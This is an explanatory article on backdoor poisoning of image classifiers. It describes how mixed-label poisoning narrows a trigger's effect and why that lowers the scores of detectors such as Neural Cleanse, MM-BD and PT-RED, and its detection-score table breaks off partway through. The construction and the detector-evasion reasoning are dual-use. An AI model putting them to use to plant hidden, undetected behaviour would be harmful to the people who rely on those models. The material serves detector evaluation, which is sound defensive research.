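# Mixed-label poisoning and adaptive attacks as tests of backdoor detectors

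## Backdoors, training labels and what a detector measures

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model performs normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. This research grew rapidly from 2017, when two groups showed how easily the attack works on neural networks. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data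 Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) carried out a similar attack on face recognition, using a pair of reading glasses as the trigger.

A backdoor detector is a procedure for finding such behaviour before anyone uses the trigger. Ordinary testing misses it because a model's accuracy is usually checked on held-out images, none of which carry the trigger. When Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. A detector therefore has to rely on some sign other than poor accuracy, and any such sign assumes something about the traces that backdoors leave. An attacker who breaks that assumption may get past the detector with a backdoor that works as well as before.

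### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including cats and dogs. Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to label cats as dogs on demand. The attacker pastes the same small patch into some cat pictures, labels them "dog" and adds them to the training set. During training, the network adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels, and the easiest way to match the labels on the altered pictures is to treat the patch as strong evidence for "dog". The patch is the trigger, cat is the source class and dog is the target class.

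The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set, so 50 doctored pictures among 50,000 make a rate of 0.1%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as

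ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ],

where f is the model, T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and t is the target class. In their definition x can be any test image. For an attack on cats alone, x has to be a cat, or the number would mix up what the attacker wanted with what the attacker got by accident.

An attacker wants a high success rate and unchanged clean accuracy from as few poisoned images as possible, because each extra image makes the poisoning more likely to be noticed. A poisoning rate of 0.1% can be enough. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) trained ten CIFAR-10 models at this rate, each with a patch trigger and a single source class. The attack succeeded on an average of 92% of source-class images with the trigger, and clean accuracy averaged 91.8%, compared with 91.6% for ten models without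 a backdoor.

The doctored cats are an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label to the target class. Its weakness is that a person who looks at the picture sees a cat labelled "dog". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger to training examples and keeping their correct labels. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual clean-label attack, in which the poisoned pictures all come from the target class. The attacker adds the trigger to real dogs labelled "dog", and may also distort whatever makes them recognisable as dogs so that the network relies on the trigger instead. Mixed-label poisoning uses correct labels for a quite different purpose.

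### Which classes the trigger affects

The attacker also chooses how many classes the trigger should work on. In an all-to-one attack, the patch makes the model classify an image of any other class as a dog. The cats-to-dogs attack is one-to-one, with one source class and one target class. A several-to-one attack has a few source classes and one target. Yang and colleagues, for example, used seven source classes on a dataset with 43 classes of German traffic signs. Other attacks have many targets, such as Gu and colleagues' "all-to-all" attack on handwritten digits, in which the trigger made the model classify every digit as the next one up. Most detectors, however, are designed for a single target class.

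A network can learn a backdoor quite different from the one the attacker intended. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), Xiang, Miller and Kesidis took classifiers with a one-to-one backdoor and put the trigger on 1,000 clean test images from each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target. Many of the classifiers also assigned a significant share of these images to the target class, which the paper calls collateral damage. *L-RED* (2020) suggests that this may happen because the network learns the trigger independently of the source class. The poisoned data contain patched cats labelled "dog" but no patched frogs, so nothing in training ties the patch to cats. In the ten one-to-one models of Yang and colleagues, collateral damage averaged 54%. In the running example, this would mean that the network also classifies more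 than half of all patched frogs, horses and automobiles as dogs.

This leakage is a nuisance for an attacker who cares only about cats, and it gives the defender something extra to find. A one-to-one backdoor that leaks this much is also hard to tell from a backdoor with several intended source classes.

### What the attacker controls

Chen and Liu's group assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the existing training data and can only add a small number of examples, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with around 50 poisoned examples in a training set of about 600,000.

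Other attackers control the training itself. Gu and colleagues consider a user who pays a cloud service to train a model or downloads a finished one. The attacker can then poison the data, change the learning rate or set the network's weights by hand, as long as the model has the architecture the user asked for and passes the user's accuracy check. Wang and colleagues regard full control of training as a strong assumption that holds in few situations, such as outsourced training or an attack by an insider. Outsourcing and downloading are not rare, but far more people can add pictures to a training set, so a detector that fails against an attacker who can only add pictures has a more serious problem than one that fails only when the attacker runs the whole training process.

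An attacker can know how a detector works without controlling training. The "adaptive attacker" in *MM-BD* has full knowledge of the defence and full control of training, but another attacker can study a published detector, work out its weak point and then only contribute data.

### What the defender holds and what an alarm means

"Backdoor detection" covers two tasks that start from different material. In poisoned-sample detection, the defender has the training set and wants to find the bad examples in it. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method that uses internal, or latent, representations, which are the lists of numbers a network's layers compute from an image on the way to a decision. If patched cats and real dogs both carry the label "dog" but have different representations, they should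 fall into separate clusters. A detector for this task flags particular images, which the defender can delete before training again. If some of the flagged images are clean, the defender loses good data.

In model inspection, the defender has the trained model and perhaps a few clean images per class, but no access to the training set. Yang and colleagues give the example of a government agency that buys a model without the right to see its data. With an older system, the data may be lost. An alarm marks the whole model as suspect and usually comes with a guess at the target class, but it doesn't identify any poisoned images. The defender can look for another model or try to repair this one, and a false alarm may lead them to discard a good classifier. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 60% of the defences work after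 training, when model inspection takes place.

Scores from the two tasks are not comparable because one is computed over pictures and the other over models. For model inspection, Yang and colleagues use detection accuracy, which counts a backdoored model as a success for the detector only if the detector flags it and names the right target class. A clean model counts as a success only if the detector doesn't flag it. A detector that flags the cats-to-dogs model but names "horse" as the target class gets no credit for that model.

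### How model inspection raises an alarm

Most detectors compute one number per class, called the detection statistic. A defender without a reference model cannot know what number would be normal for "dog", so these detectors compare the classes with each other and raise an alarm if one class's number is far from the rest.

MM-BD, the detector of Wang and colleagues, searches for the largest margin a network can give each class. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. A logit is the raw score the network gives a class before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For each class, MM-BD starts from 30 images of random noise, changes the pixels of each step by step to increase the margin, and keeps the largest margin it reaches. The resulting image need not look like a recognizable object, and the method requires neither clean pictures nor a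 guess about the form of the trigger.

The target class should stand out because the trigger is so uniform. Real dogs differ in breed, pose and lighting, while the patch is the same in every poisoned picture. Wang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to this repetition, which pushes the logit for "dog" up and the other logits down. They support the argument with a short derivation for a simplified, linear classifier. Give each class a weight vector **w**, so that its logit for an image **x** is the product **w·x**, and suppose that after training the correct label of every training example wins by a margin of at least τ. For a clean cat **x**,

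**w**cat·**x** − **w**dog·**x** ≥ τ.

For the same cat with a trigger **v** added and the label "dog",

**w**dog·(**x** + **v**) − **w**cat·(**x** + **v**) ≥ τ.

Adding the two lines cancels **x** and leaves

**w**dog·**v** − **w**cat·**v** ≥ 2τ.

The trigger on its own therefore favours "dog" over "cat" by at least 2τ, twice the margin that the assumption guarantees for a real picture, because it has to cancel all the evidence for "cat" and then favour "dog" by a further τ. This result is only suggestive. Real networks are not linear, and with cat as the only source class, the inequality compares "dog" only with "cat", whereas MM-BD measures the margin against the strongest of all nine other classes.

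Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, three classes and 500 training points per class. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. The target class had an abnormally large maximum margin in both cases. This was clearer with 100 points, so heavier poisoning made the backdoor more reliable but also easier to detect.

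To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, MM-BD sets it aside and fits a probability distribution to the margins of the other classes. It then computes

p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1),

where r is the largest margin, K is the number of classes, and H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below r. The exponent allows for the fact that r is the largest of several numbers, and the largest of several numbers is always somewhat extreme. If p falls below 0.05, the detector raises an alarm and names the class with the largest margin as the target. With ten classes this means that the margin for "dog" has to exceed about 99.4% of the distribution fitted to the other nine. In theory the rule gives a false alarm for one clean model in twenty. In the trials that Yang and colleagues ran on clean CIFAR-10 models, the rate was 14%, perhaps because nine numbers are not much to fit a distribution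 to.

Other detectors apply the same logic to other statistics. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, computes for each class a small patch that would push clean images from the other classes into it. It flags a class if the patch is unusually small, since this suggests that a shortcut into the class already exists.

These statistics measure how far one class lies from the others, not the backdoor itself. Yang and colleagues point out two ways the gap can close. The trigger may leave too weak a mark, so the statistic for "dog" drops back towards the rest. Or another class that was not attacked may be so easy to recognise that its statistic rivals that of "dog". In either case, the patch can still make the model classify cats as dogs.

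### Why a detector needs a stress test

A published detection rate depends on both the detector and the attack it was tested against. UNICORN, a detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger, had a reported detection accuracy of 95% against a patch attack with a poisoning rate of 5%. Yang and colleagues tested it against a patch attack with a poisoning rate of 0.1% and measured 54%, although the backdoor still worked almost every time.

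A stress test makes this comparison deliberately. The tester changes the attack in a way that affects whether the detector's assumption holds, checks that the backdoor still works, and measures how much the detection rate drops. The check matters because missing a backdoor that doesn't work is only a minor failure. Such tests are uncommon, and Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test their defences against attackers who know how those defences work.

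Yang, Miller and Kesidis present two such tests together in their 2025 paper. In mixed-label poisoning, the attacker adds a patch to pictures of cats and labels them as dogs, and also adds the patch to some pictures from other classes, such as frogs and horses, but keeps their correct labels. The network then learns to react to the patch mainly on cats, which reduces the collateral damage that would help reveal the backdoor.

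In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the trigger or the poisoned data to break the assumption the detector relies on. Yang and colleagues attacked their own method this way. It assumes that the network represents a trigger differently from the target class, so they used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for "dog".

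## How a mixed-label poisoned dataset is made

In the mixed-label version of the cats-to-dogs attack, the training set also contains patched frogs, horses and ships with their correct labels. Real dogs never get the patch. Yang and colleagues define the attack for any number of source and target classes. The mislabelled patched images come from the source classes, and the correctly labelled patched images come from every class that is neither a source nor a target. The attacker only needs to be able to add images to the training set, and doesn't need control of the training process or a copy of the model.

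The correctly labelled pictures, such as a patched frog labelled "frog", contradict the rule "a patch means dog", so training pushes the network towards the narrower rule "a patch on a cat means dog".

The linear classifier that Wang and colleagues used to explain MM-BD makes this more precise. There, a trigger **v** on mislabelled cats had to favour "dog" over "cat" by at least 2τ, and nothing limited how far it could favour "dog" over the other classes. A patched frog **x** with its correct label adds the condition

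**w**frog·(**x** + **v**) − **w**dog·(**x** + **v**) ≥ τ,

which rearranges to

**w**dog·**v** − **w**frog·**v** ≤ (**w**frog·**x** − **w**dog·**x**) − τ.

If the patch now raises the "dog" score relative to "frog", it must do so by less than the frog image's original lead for "frog" over "dog". A linear classifier can satisfy both conditions if the patch greatly lowers the "cat" score. A deep network can also respond specifically to the combination of a patch and a cat.

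### The three poisoning rates

Because the attack uses two kinds of poisoned image, Yang and colleagues use three rates:

- dirty poisoning rate = mislabelled images with the trigger ÷ all training images
- clean poisoning rate = correctly labelled images with the trigger ÷ all training images
- overall poisoning rate = dirty rate + clean rate

In a pure dirty-label attack the clean rate is zero, so the overall rate equals the dirty rate. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues set both rates to 0.1%. With 50,000 training images, this means 50 patched cats labelled "dog" and 50 patched images with correct labels, or 0.2% overall. If the attacker spreads the correctly labelled patched images evenly over the eight remaining classes, each class of 5,000 images contains six or seven of them.

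The main experiments set the clean rate equal to the dirty rate, and the results list each attack by its dirty rate. A mixed-label model listed at 0.1% is therefore trained on twice as many patched images as a dirty-label model listed at the same rate. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the extra images, but it requires the attacker to add more patched images to the dataset.

The numbers are much larger in some of the other experiments. For the patch attack on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, the dirty rate is 3.2% of 39,209 images, or about 1,255 mislabelled signs from seven source classes. The attacker also adds the patch to as many correctly labelled signs from the other 35 non-target classes. The most extreme case is a semi-transparent patch on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. At a dirty rate of 14%,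 the attacker mislabels 2,800 of 20,000 images, which is four-fifths of the images in the seven source classes. Including the correctly labelled images, the overall rate is 28%, a share of the dataset that few attackers who can only contribute data would control.

### How much of the leakage remains

The formula for collateral damage has the same form as the one for attack success, but covers only images from the unintended classes:

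CD = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ], for x from any class outside S and T.

This share would be above zero even without a backdoor, because an ordinary classifier mistakes some frogs for dogs. *L-RED* therefore uses the term "collateral damage" only if the trigger makes such errors significantly more common than on clean images. Yang and colleagues instead report the raw share. Their clean CIFAR-10 models misclassify about 8% of test images, so if the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1% of frogs would be classified as dogs even without a backdoor.

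*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* attributes the leakage to resemblance between the source class and other classes, whereas *L-RED* suggests that the model learns the trigger independently of the source class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) supports independent learning. It describes traffic-sign classifiers poisoned with 200 triggered images from a single source class. The models assigned 54.6% of triggered images across all classes to the target. They also assigned 98.7% of random images with the trigger to the target, though these images belonged to no class, so the trigger evidently worked without features of the source class. Resemblance may still explain why some classes leak more than others. *UMD* (2023), another detector paper, reports leakage rates above 80% for several unintended classes in one-to-one attacks.

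Tang and colleagues also found that the variety of classes among the mislabelled images matters more than the number of images. The network assigned 67.1% of all triggered images to the target class when 2,000 mislabelled images came from one class, and 95.8% when the 2,000 came from ten classes. The network learns from the range of classes in which the trigger appears, which may be why a few correctly labelled images per class reduce this share so much.

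Yang and colleagues compared dirty-label and mixed-label versions of four triggers: an opaque patch, a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, a slight change to one pixel (four on TinyImageNet), and a semi-transparent patch. The CIFAR-10 attacks have one source class and the others have seven. Each figure is an average over ten models, and the dirty-label result comes before the mixed-label result.

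| Dataset and trigger | Attack success (%) | Collateral damage (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 92.16 → 92.11 | 54.27 → 24.55 | 91.84 → 90.85 |
| CIFAR-10, chessboard | 90.53 → 93.98 | 58.36 → 24.44 | 91.43 → 90.22 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 93.01 → 92.01 | 36.38 → 4.26 | 92.68 → 91.63 |
| CIFAR-10, semi-transparent patch | 90.52 → 91.67 | 41.75 → 6.48 | 91.32 → 90.47 |
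| GTSRB, patch | 100.00 → 99.14 | 98.84 → 6.54 | 95.58 → 93.12 |
| GTSRB, chessboard | 96.80 → 96.88 | 16.33 → 1.04 | 94.93 → 94.26 |
| GTSRB, pixel | 96.99 → 96.43 | 85.75 → 4.09 | 95.27 → 96.43 |
| GTSRB, semi-transparent patch | 93.77 → 95.77 | 10.88 → 1.59 | 94.64 → 94.52 |
| TinyImageNet, patch | 98.61 → 85.21 | 90.43 → 34.14 | 65.37 → 64.70 |
| TinyImageNet, chessboard | 97.77 → 84.74 | 91.22 → 25.00 | 64.52 → 64.83 |
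| TinyImageNet, pixels | 93.60 → 84.69 | 82.75 → 28.95 | 64.20 → 64.94 |
| TinyImageNet, semi-transparent patch | 90.52 → 86.05 | 83.28 → 20.12 | 65.98 → 66.07 |

Adding counterexamples reduces collateral damage in all twelve comparisons. The drop is largest for the patch on traffic signs with seven source classes, which worked on almost every sign without counterexamples and on about one unintended sign in fifteen with them. Yang and colleagues call the mixed-label attack more "surgical". That description fits the pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 well but fits the CIFAR-10 patch less well, because the patch still makes the model label about a quarter of the unintended pictures, such as frogs and horses, as dogs.

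Adding more counterexamples narrows the backdoor further, but the first few dozen provide most of the benefit to an attacker. Yang and colleagues kept the dirty rate of the CIFAR-10 patch attack at 0.1% and varied the clean rate. At a clean rate of 0.05%, or 25 correctly labelled images, collateral damage fell from 54% to 29%. It was 25% with 50 images, 12.5% with 100 and 11.8% with 150. The attack success rate held steady with up to 50 images but was 87% with 100 and 89% with 150, so the backdoor had begun to fail on some of the patched cats.

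### What the attacker gives up

The narrower backdoor usually lowers clean accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10 the drop is about one percentage point for every trigger, and the largest drop on any dataset is 2.5 points, for the patch trigger on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. A buyer would hardly notice this without a clean version of the same model for comparison. On TinyImageNet accuracy rises slightly for three of the four triggers, but changes this small may be chance, since Yang and colleagues don't report the spread across the ten models. The apparent gain for the pixel trigger on GTSRB may be a copying error, because they give the same number, 96.43%, for clean accuracy and attack success.

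Mixed-label poisoning reduces attack success more on TinyImageNet. The patch trigger's success rate drops from 98.6% to 85.2%, and the other triggers lose between 4 and 13 points. The weaker backdoor may explain part of the fall in collateral damage there, but it cannot be the main reason, since collateral damage falls by 54 to 66 points. Still, a detector that misses a mixed-label model on TinyImageNet has missed a somewhat less effective attack than the dirty-label version, so the two are not directly comparable.

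### Earlier attacks built the same way

Tang and colleagues used the mixed-label construction six years before Yang and colleagues described the attack as "novel" in the 2025 paper and again in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Tang and colleagues' targeted contamination attack (TaCT) combines mislabelled images from the source class with "cover images", which carry the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. They explain, much as Yang and colleagues do, that the cover images force the model to learn a more complicated rule, in which the trigger works only together with the content of a source-class image.

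Tang and colleagues tested TaCT on a traffic-sign classifier, using mislabelled images from one source class that made up 2% of the training set. Similar attacks without cover images had sent about 60% of all triggered images to the target class. With TaCT, misclassification outside the source class was 12.1% when cover images made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 39 pictures, and 4.7% when they made up 0.7%. Adding more cover images did not reduce it further. The attack succeeded on 96% to 98% of source-class images throughout.

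Other researchers soon treated cover images as standard. *CASSOCK* (2022) tries to improve existing source-specific backdoor attacks by making the trigger more transparent on the mislabelled images than on the cover images. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) states that a source-specific attack requires cover images. In its example, the attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake person A for person D when A wears certain sunglasses. The attacker also adds correctly labelled pictures of person B in the same sunglasses, so that the system still recognises B. Adding more cover images makes the trigger work less often on people other than A.

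*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used correctly labelled counterexamples to make a network learn the intended trigger, a slight warp of the whole image that is too subtle for most people to notice. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the usual way reacted to the pixel-level traces the warp left rather than to the particular warp, so Neural Cleanse could expose the backdoor. To prevent this, they applied the true warp and the target label to 10% of the training images, and applied a randomly disturbed warp to another 20%, which kept their correct labels. The resulting CIFAR-10 model assigned 99.6% of images with the true warp to the target class and classified 93.6% of images with a disturbed warp correctly.

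Unlike cover images, which limit the classes on which a backdoor works, these noise images limit which pattern activates it. WaNet's main experiments were all-to-one attacks, in which every class except the target was a source, so there was no collateral damage to reduce. Nguyen and Tran also assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. WaNet is thus related to the mixed-label attack but is not an earlier version of it. Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack, which Yang and colleagues use as one of their adaptive tests, also includes correctly labelled images with the trigger.

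The claim of novelty does not hold for the basic construction, and Yang and colleagues do not cite *Demon in the Variant*. They do extend that paper's attack, TaCT, into a more demanding and systematic test. In its main detector tests, TaCT drew cover images from two classes, while the mixed-label attack draws them from all classes outside the source and target sets. Yang and colleagues also separate the dirty rate from the clean rate, choose the lowest dirty rate at which each attack still works well, and test the resulting attacks against a wider range of model-inspection detectors.

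### Two other uses of correct labels

An ordinary clean-label attack adds the trigger only to images of the target class, so the correct labels hide the poisoning from people. But according to *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a network can recognise a dog, for example, from the dog itself and ignore the trigger. In text classification, Kirci and Gursoy's *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) addresses this by adding the trigger to target-class texts that a model has difficulty classifying, which makes the network more likely to rely on the trigger.

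A mixed-label attacker benefits from the same tendency to ignore the trigger. The network can recognise a patched frog without using the patch, and the patch doesn't help it tell apart the eight classes on which it appears with correct labels. A person who checks the labels can still find the 50 cats labelled "dog" as easily as in a pure dirty-label attack, and the extra patched frogs and horses may even make the patch easier to spot.

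The similar term "mix-label" means something else in research on text classifiers. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024), half of the poisoned examples in the mix-label setting are dirty-label and half are clean-label examples from the target class. In the cats-to-dogs attack, these would be patched cats and patched dogs, all labelled "dog". This would strengthen the general link between the patch and the target class that mixed-label poisoning is meant to restrict. A defence that performs well in the mix-label setting may therefore still fail against a mixed-label attack. Closer comparisons are more likely to appear under the terms "source-specific backdoor" and "cover samples".

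## Why mixed-label poisoning lowers the scores of standard detectors

Yang and colleagues ran five published detectors on the dirty-label and mixed-label versions of their attacks. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's average score fell from 75.5% to 37% and MM-BD's from 54.5% to 18%, while PT-RED's fell only from 75% to 66%. All three detectors look for a class or pair of classes with an abnormal statistic, but they compute that statistic from different images, which probably explains much of the difference in how far their scores fell. The paper gives only the final scores, not the mask sizes, perturbation sizes and margins behind them, so any explanation of how correct labels change those values must be inferred from how each detector works.

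### Neural Cleanse

To test "dog" as a possible target, Neural Cleanse takes clean images of all the other classes and looks for one small alteration that makes the network classify them all as dogs. The alteration consists of a pattern **p**, which is itself an image, and a mask **m**, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Together they turn an image **x** into

**x′** = (1 − **m**) ⊙ **x** + **m** ⊙ **p**,

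where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A pixel with mask value 0 stays as it was, and a pixel with mask value 1 takes its colour from the pattern. The detector adjusts **m** and **p** to minimise

Σ L( f(**x′**), t ) + λ‖**m**‖₁.

The sum runs over the clean images of every class except the candidate target t. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network confidently assigns the image to t. ‖**m**‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on large masks.

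The size of the finished mask is the detection statistic. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the detector then compares the masks by their median absolute deviation. If M is the median mask size and MAD is the median distance of the masks from M, the anomaly index of class t is

index(t) = | ‖**m**ₜ‖₁ − M | / (C × MAD),

where C, about 1.48, puts the result on the scale of a standard deviation. The detector raises an alarm if a class has an unusually small mask and an index above 2.

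Some invented numbers show how the detector can fail. Suppose the masks for nine CIFAR-10 classes cover 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 pixels, and the mask for "dog" covers 20. The median is 80 and the MAD is 10, so "dog" has an index of about 4 and the detector flags it. If the mask for "dog" covered 55 pixels instead, it would still be the smallest of the ten, but its index would be only 1.7 and the detector would not flag it.

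Mixed labels should enlarge the mask, because Neural Cleanse needs an alteration that works on all the other classes together. Yang and colleagues gave it ten clean images per class, so cats make up only a ninth of the images it uses to test "dog". Based on their figures for attack success and collateral damage, the attacker's own dirty-label patch would convert (92 + 8 × 54) / 9, or about 58%, of these images, while the mixed-label patch would convert 32%. For the pixel trigger, mixed labels lower the share from 43% to 14%. Neural Cleanse then has to convert most of the remaining images by other means, such as adding parts of a dog, and this takes more pixels.

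A larger mask for the target class is also harder to distinguish from the masks of classes that nobody attacked. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find an alteration that works almost perfectly for a clean class. On CIFAR-10, one such "trigger" looked like an airplane, and the model predicted "airplane". The paper also reports that the search can stop at a poor solution and miss the kind of patch the detector was designed to find.

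Pooled searches were known to have a weakness before detectors were compared on mixed-label attacks. *L-RED* warns that detection suffers when the classes a defender pools differ from the attacker's source classes. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Neural Cleanse with its usual settings found all 25 backdoors when the attacker used all nine other classes as sources. With a single source class, it found 16% of the backdoors with a faint chessboard trigger and 36% of those with a four-pixel trigger. These single-source attacks were dirty-label and leaked heavily in many of the classifiers, so a pooled search can miss a backdoor even when leakage is heavy.

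The patch attack in Yang and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence that leakage can help detectors, because the dirty poisoning rate is 0.1% in all three versions. Neural Cleanse scored 90% when every class except the target was a source, 94% with one source class and dirty labels, and 48% with one source class and mixed labels. Cutting the number of source classes from nine to one therefore did not lower its score as long as the trigger still worked on many images from the other eight.

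### PT-RED

PT-RED, the detector that *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* introduced, tests one pair of classes at a time. To test cats to dogs, it uses only clean cats and looks for the smallest perturbation **v** that makes most of them look like dogs to the network. For a source class s and a target class t, the problem is to

minimise ‖**v**‖, subject to Pr[ f(**x** + **v**) = t ] ≥ π for clean images **x** of class s.

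In the paper's main experiments, π is 0.8, so the perturbation has to work on four out of five cat images. The search starts with no perturbation and changes the pixel values step by step until the perturbation works on that share of the images.

Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs of source and target classes. PT-RED takes the reciprocal of each pair's perturbation size, so unusually small perturbations give unusually large values. It then fits a distribution to the 81 smallest reciprocals, leaving out the nine largest because a backdoor with one target class can involve up to nine pairs, and including them would make the backdoor look normal. The test on the largest reciprocal has the same form as MM-BD's, with an exponent of 90, the number of pairs. PT-RED outputs both a source and a target class, but the scores in Yang and colleagues require only the target to be correct.

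Training on patched frogs with their correct label should do little harm to this search. The cats-to-dogs test uses no frogs, and the mixed-label trigger still works on about 92% of cats, so that pair should still need only a small perturbation. But the detector loses the extra pairs that leakage creates. When a cats-to-dogs trigger also works on frogs, the frogs-to-dogs pair needs only a small perturbation too, which gives PT-RED another chance to identify "dog" as the target class.

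These extra pairs can both help and hinder detection. When the developers of PT-RED fitted the distribution to all 90 reciprocals, the detection rate for the single-source four-pixel attack fell from 92% to 48%. Some of the small perturbations that spoiled the fit probably came from leakage. The developers also expected that PT-RED would identify the true source classes more easily if an attack caused no collateral damage. They proposed such an attack as future work, in which the attacker would add the trigger to correctly labelled images from all classes except the source and target. Two of the three developers, Miller and Kesidis, later tested this mixed-label attack with Yang.

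PT-RED has a wide margin for error on triggers of the kind it assumes. In one experiment, the developers trained 25 classifiers with a chessboard trigger of size 1.2, about as large as the perturbations that unattacked pairs needed. PT-RED detected all 25 backdoors because a much fainter chessboard, with an average size of 0.10, activated them. If mixed labels make a network need a somewhat stronger trigger, the attacked pair may still be easy to distinguish from the others.

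PT-RED's detection accuracy on opaque patches is already too low to show much about the effect of mixed labels. Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 23% on single-source patch attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% on single-source chessboard attacks. PT-RED does poorly on patches because it adds the same numbers to the pixels of every image, whereas a patch replaces the pixels, so the numbers needed to produce the patch differ from image to image.

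### MM-BD

In symbols, the search that MM-BD runs for each class t is to

maximise g_t(**x**) − max g_k(**x**) over all images **x**, with k ranging over the classes other than t.

Here g_t is the logit of class t. The correctly labelled frogs can affect the second term, which takes the largest logit among all the other classes, even though the formula includes no source class.

The linear classifier from the earlier derivations shows how. The trigger **v** on its own gives "dog" the margin

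margin(**v**) = min over k of ( **w**dog·**v** − **w**k·**v** ),

where k ranges over the nine other classes. The smallest of the nine differences decides the result. If the attacker mislabels patched images from all nine classes, each difference has to be at least 2τ, and so does the margin. With cats alone there is no such guarantee for the margin, though a trigger that leaks will often favour "dog" over other classes as well.

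For the other classes, correct labels instead set an upper limit on how much the trigger can favour "dog". For "frog", this limit is the smallest original lead among the patched frogs, minus τ. If that lead is exactly τ, the trigger cannot favour "dog" over "frog" at all, so its own margin is zero or less. A mixed-label attack sets such a limit for each of the eight classes, and the lowest of these caps the trigger's margin.

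The effect is less certain in a deep network, which can learn to respond to a patch and a cat together. MM-BD could in principle find an image that contains both. But Wang and colleagues attribute the large margin partly to the trigger lowering the logits of the other classes. In a mixed-label training set, a patch that lowers the "frog" logit causes errors on patched frogs, so training discourages the network from learning this response.

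Some results in the original MM-BD paper fit this reasoning. The paper describes the detector as effective for any number of source classes, but on its five CIFAR-10 triggers MM-BD averaged 98% when all nine other classes were sources and 85% when only one was. The pattern also appears in Yang and colleagues' experiments with the patch attack at a 0.1% dirty rate, where MM-BD scored 82% with nine source classes, 66% with one source class and dirty labels, and 40% with mixed labels. Unlike Neural Cleanse's score, MM-BD's had already fallen before the attacker added any correct labels, which suggests that leakage only partly makes up for the missing source classes.

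### UNICORN and BTI-DBF

UNICORN trains a small image-to-image network to imitate whatever the attacker does to an image, so the trigger need not be a patch or an added perturbation. It then measures how often the network's changes send clean images to each class. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, a model passes if this rate is at most 90% for every class. Mixed labels should make it harder to exceed 90% for "dog", since a faithful copy of the trigger no longer works on most other classes. But the network can also change images in other ways, and these evidently can push the rate above 90% even in clean models, since UNICORN passed only 52% of the clean CIFAR-10 models.

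BTI-DBF, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learns an imitation of the trigger, after separating the features that the network uses for ordinary classification from the rest. It takes the class that the model then predicts most often as the target. The original version cannot declare a model clean, so Yang and colleagues added a rule that raises an alarm if the most frequent class accounts for more than 1/K of the predictions, where K is the number of classes. One class nearly always exceeds this share, and BTI-DBF flagged every clean CIFAR-10 and GTSRB model. Its scores on backdoored models for these datasets therefore mostly measure how often it picks the right class, rather than whether it can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. It is hard to see how the same rule could pass 68% of the clean TinyImageNet models, as the paper reports. A stricter rule, which raises an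 alarm only if all predictions fall in one class, passed 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 models but cut the average score on the dirty-label attacks from 86% to 53%.

### The scores on twelve attacks

The table gives detection accuracy in percent, with the dirty-label score before the mixed-label score. Each score comes from running the detector five times on each of ten models. The BTI-DBF scores use the looser of its two rules. Yang and colleagues did not run UNICORN on TinyImageNet because it was too slow.

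| Dataset and trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 94 → 48 | 10 → 12 | 66 → 40 | 80 → 56 | 84 → 60 |
| CIFAR-10, chessboard | 70 → 42 | 100 → 90 | 32 → 0 | 28 → 22 | 86 → 52 |
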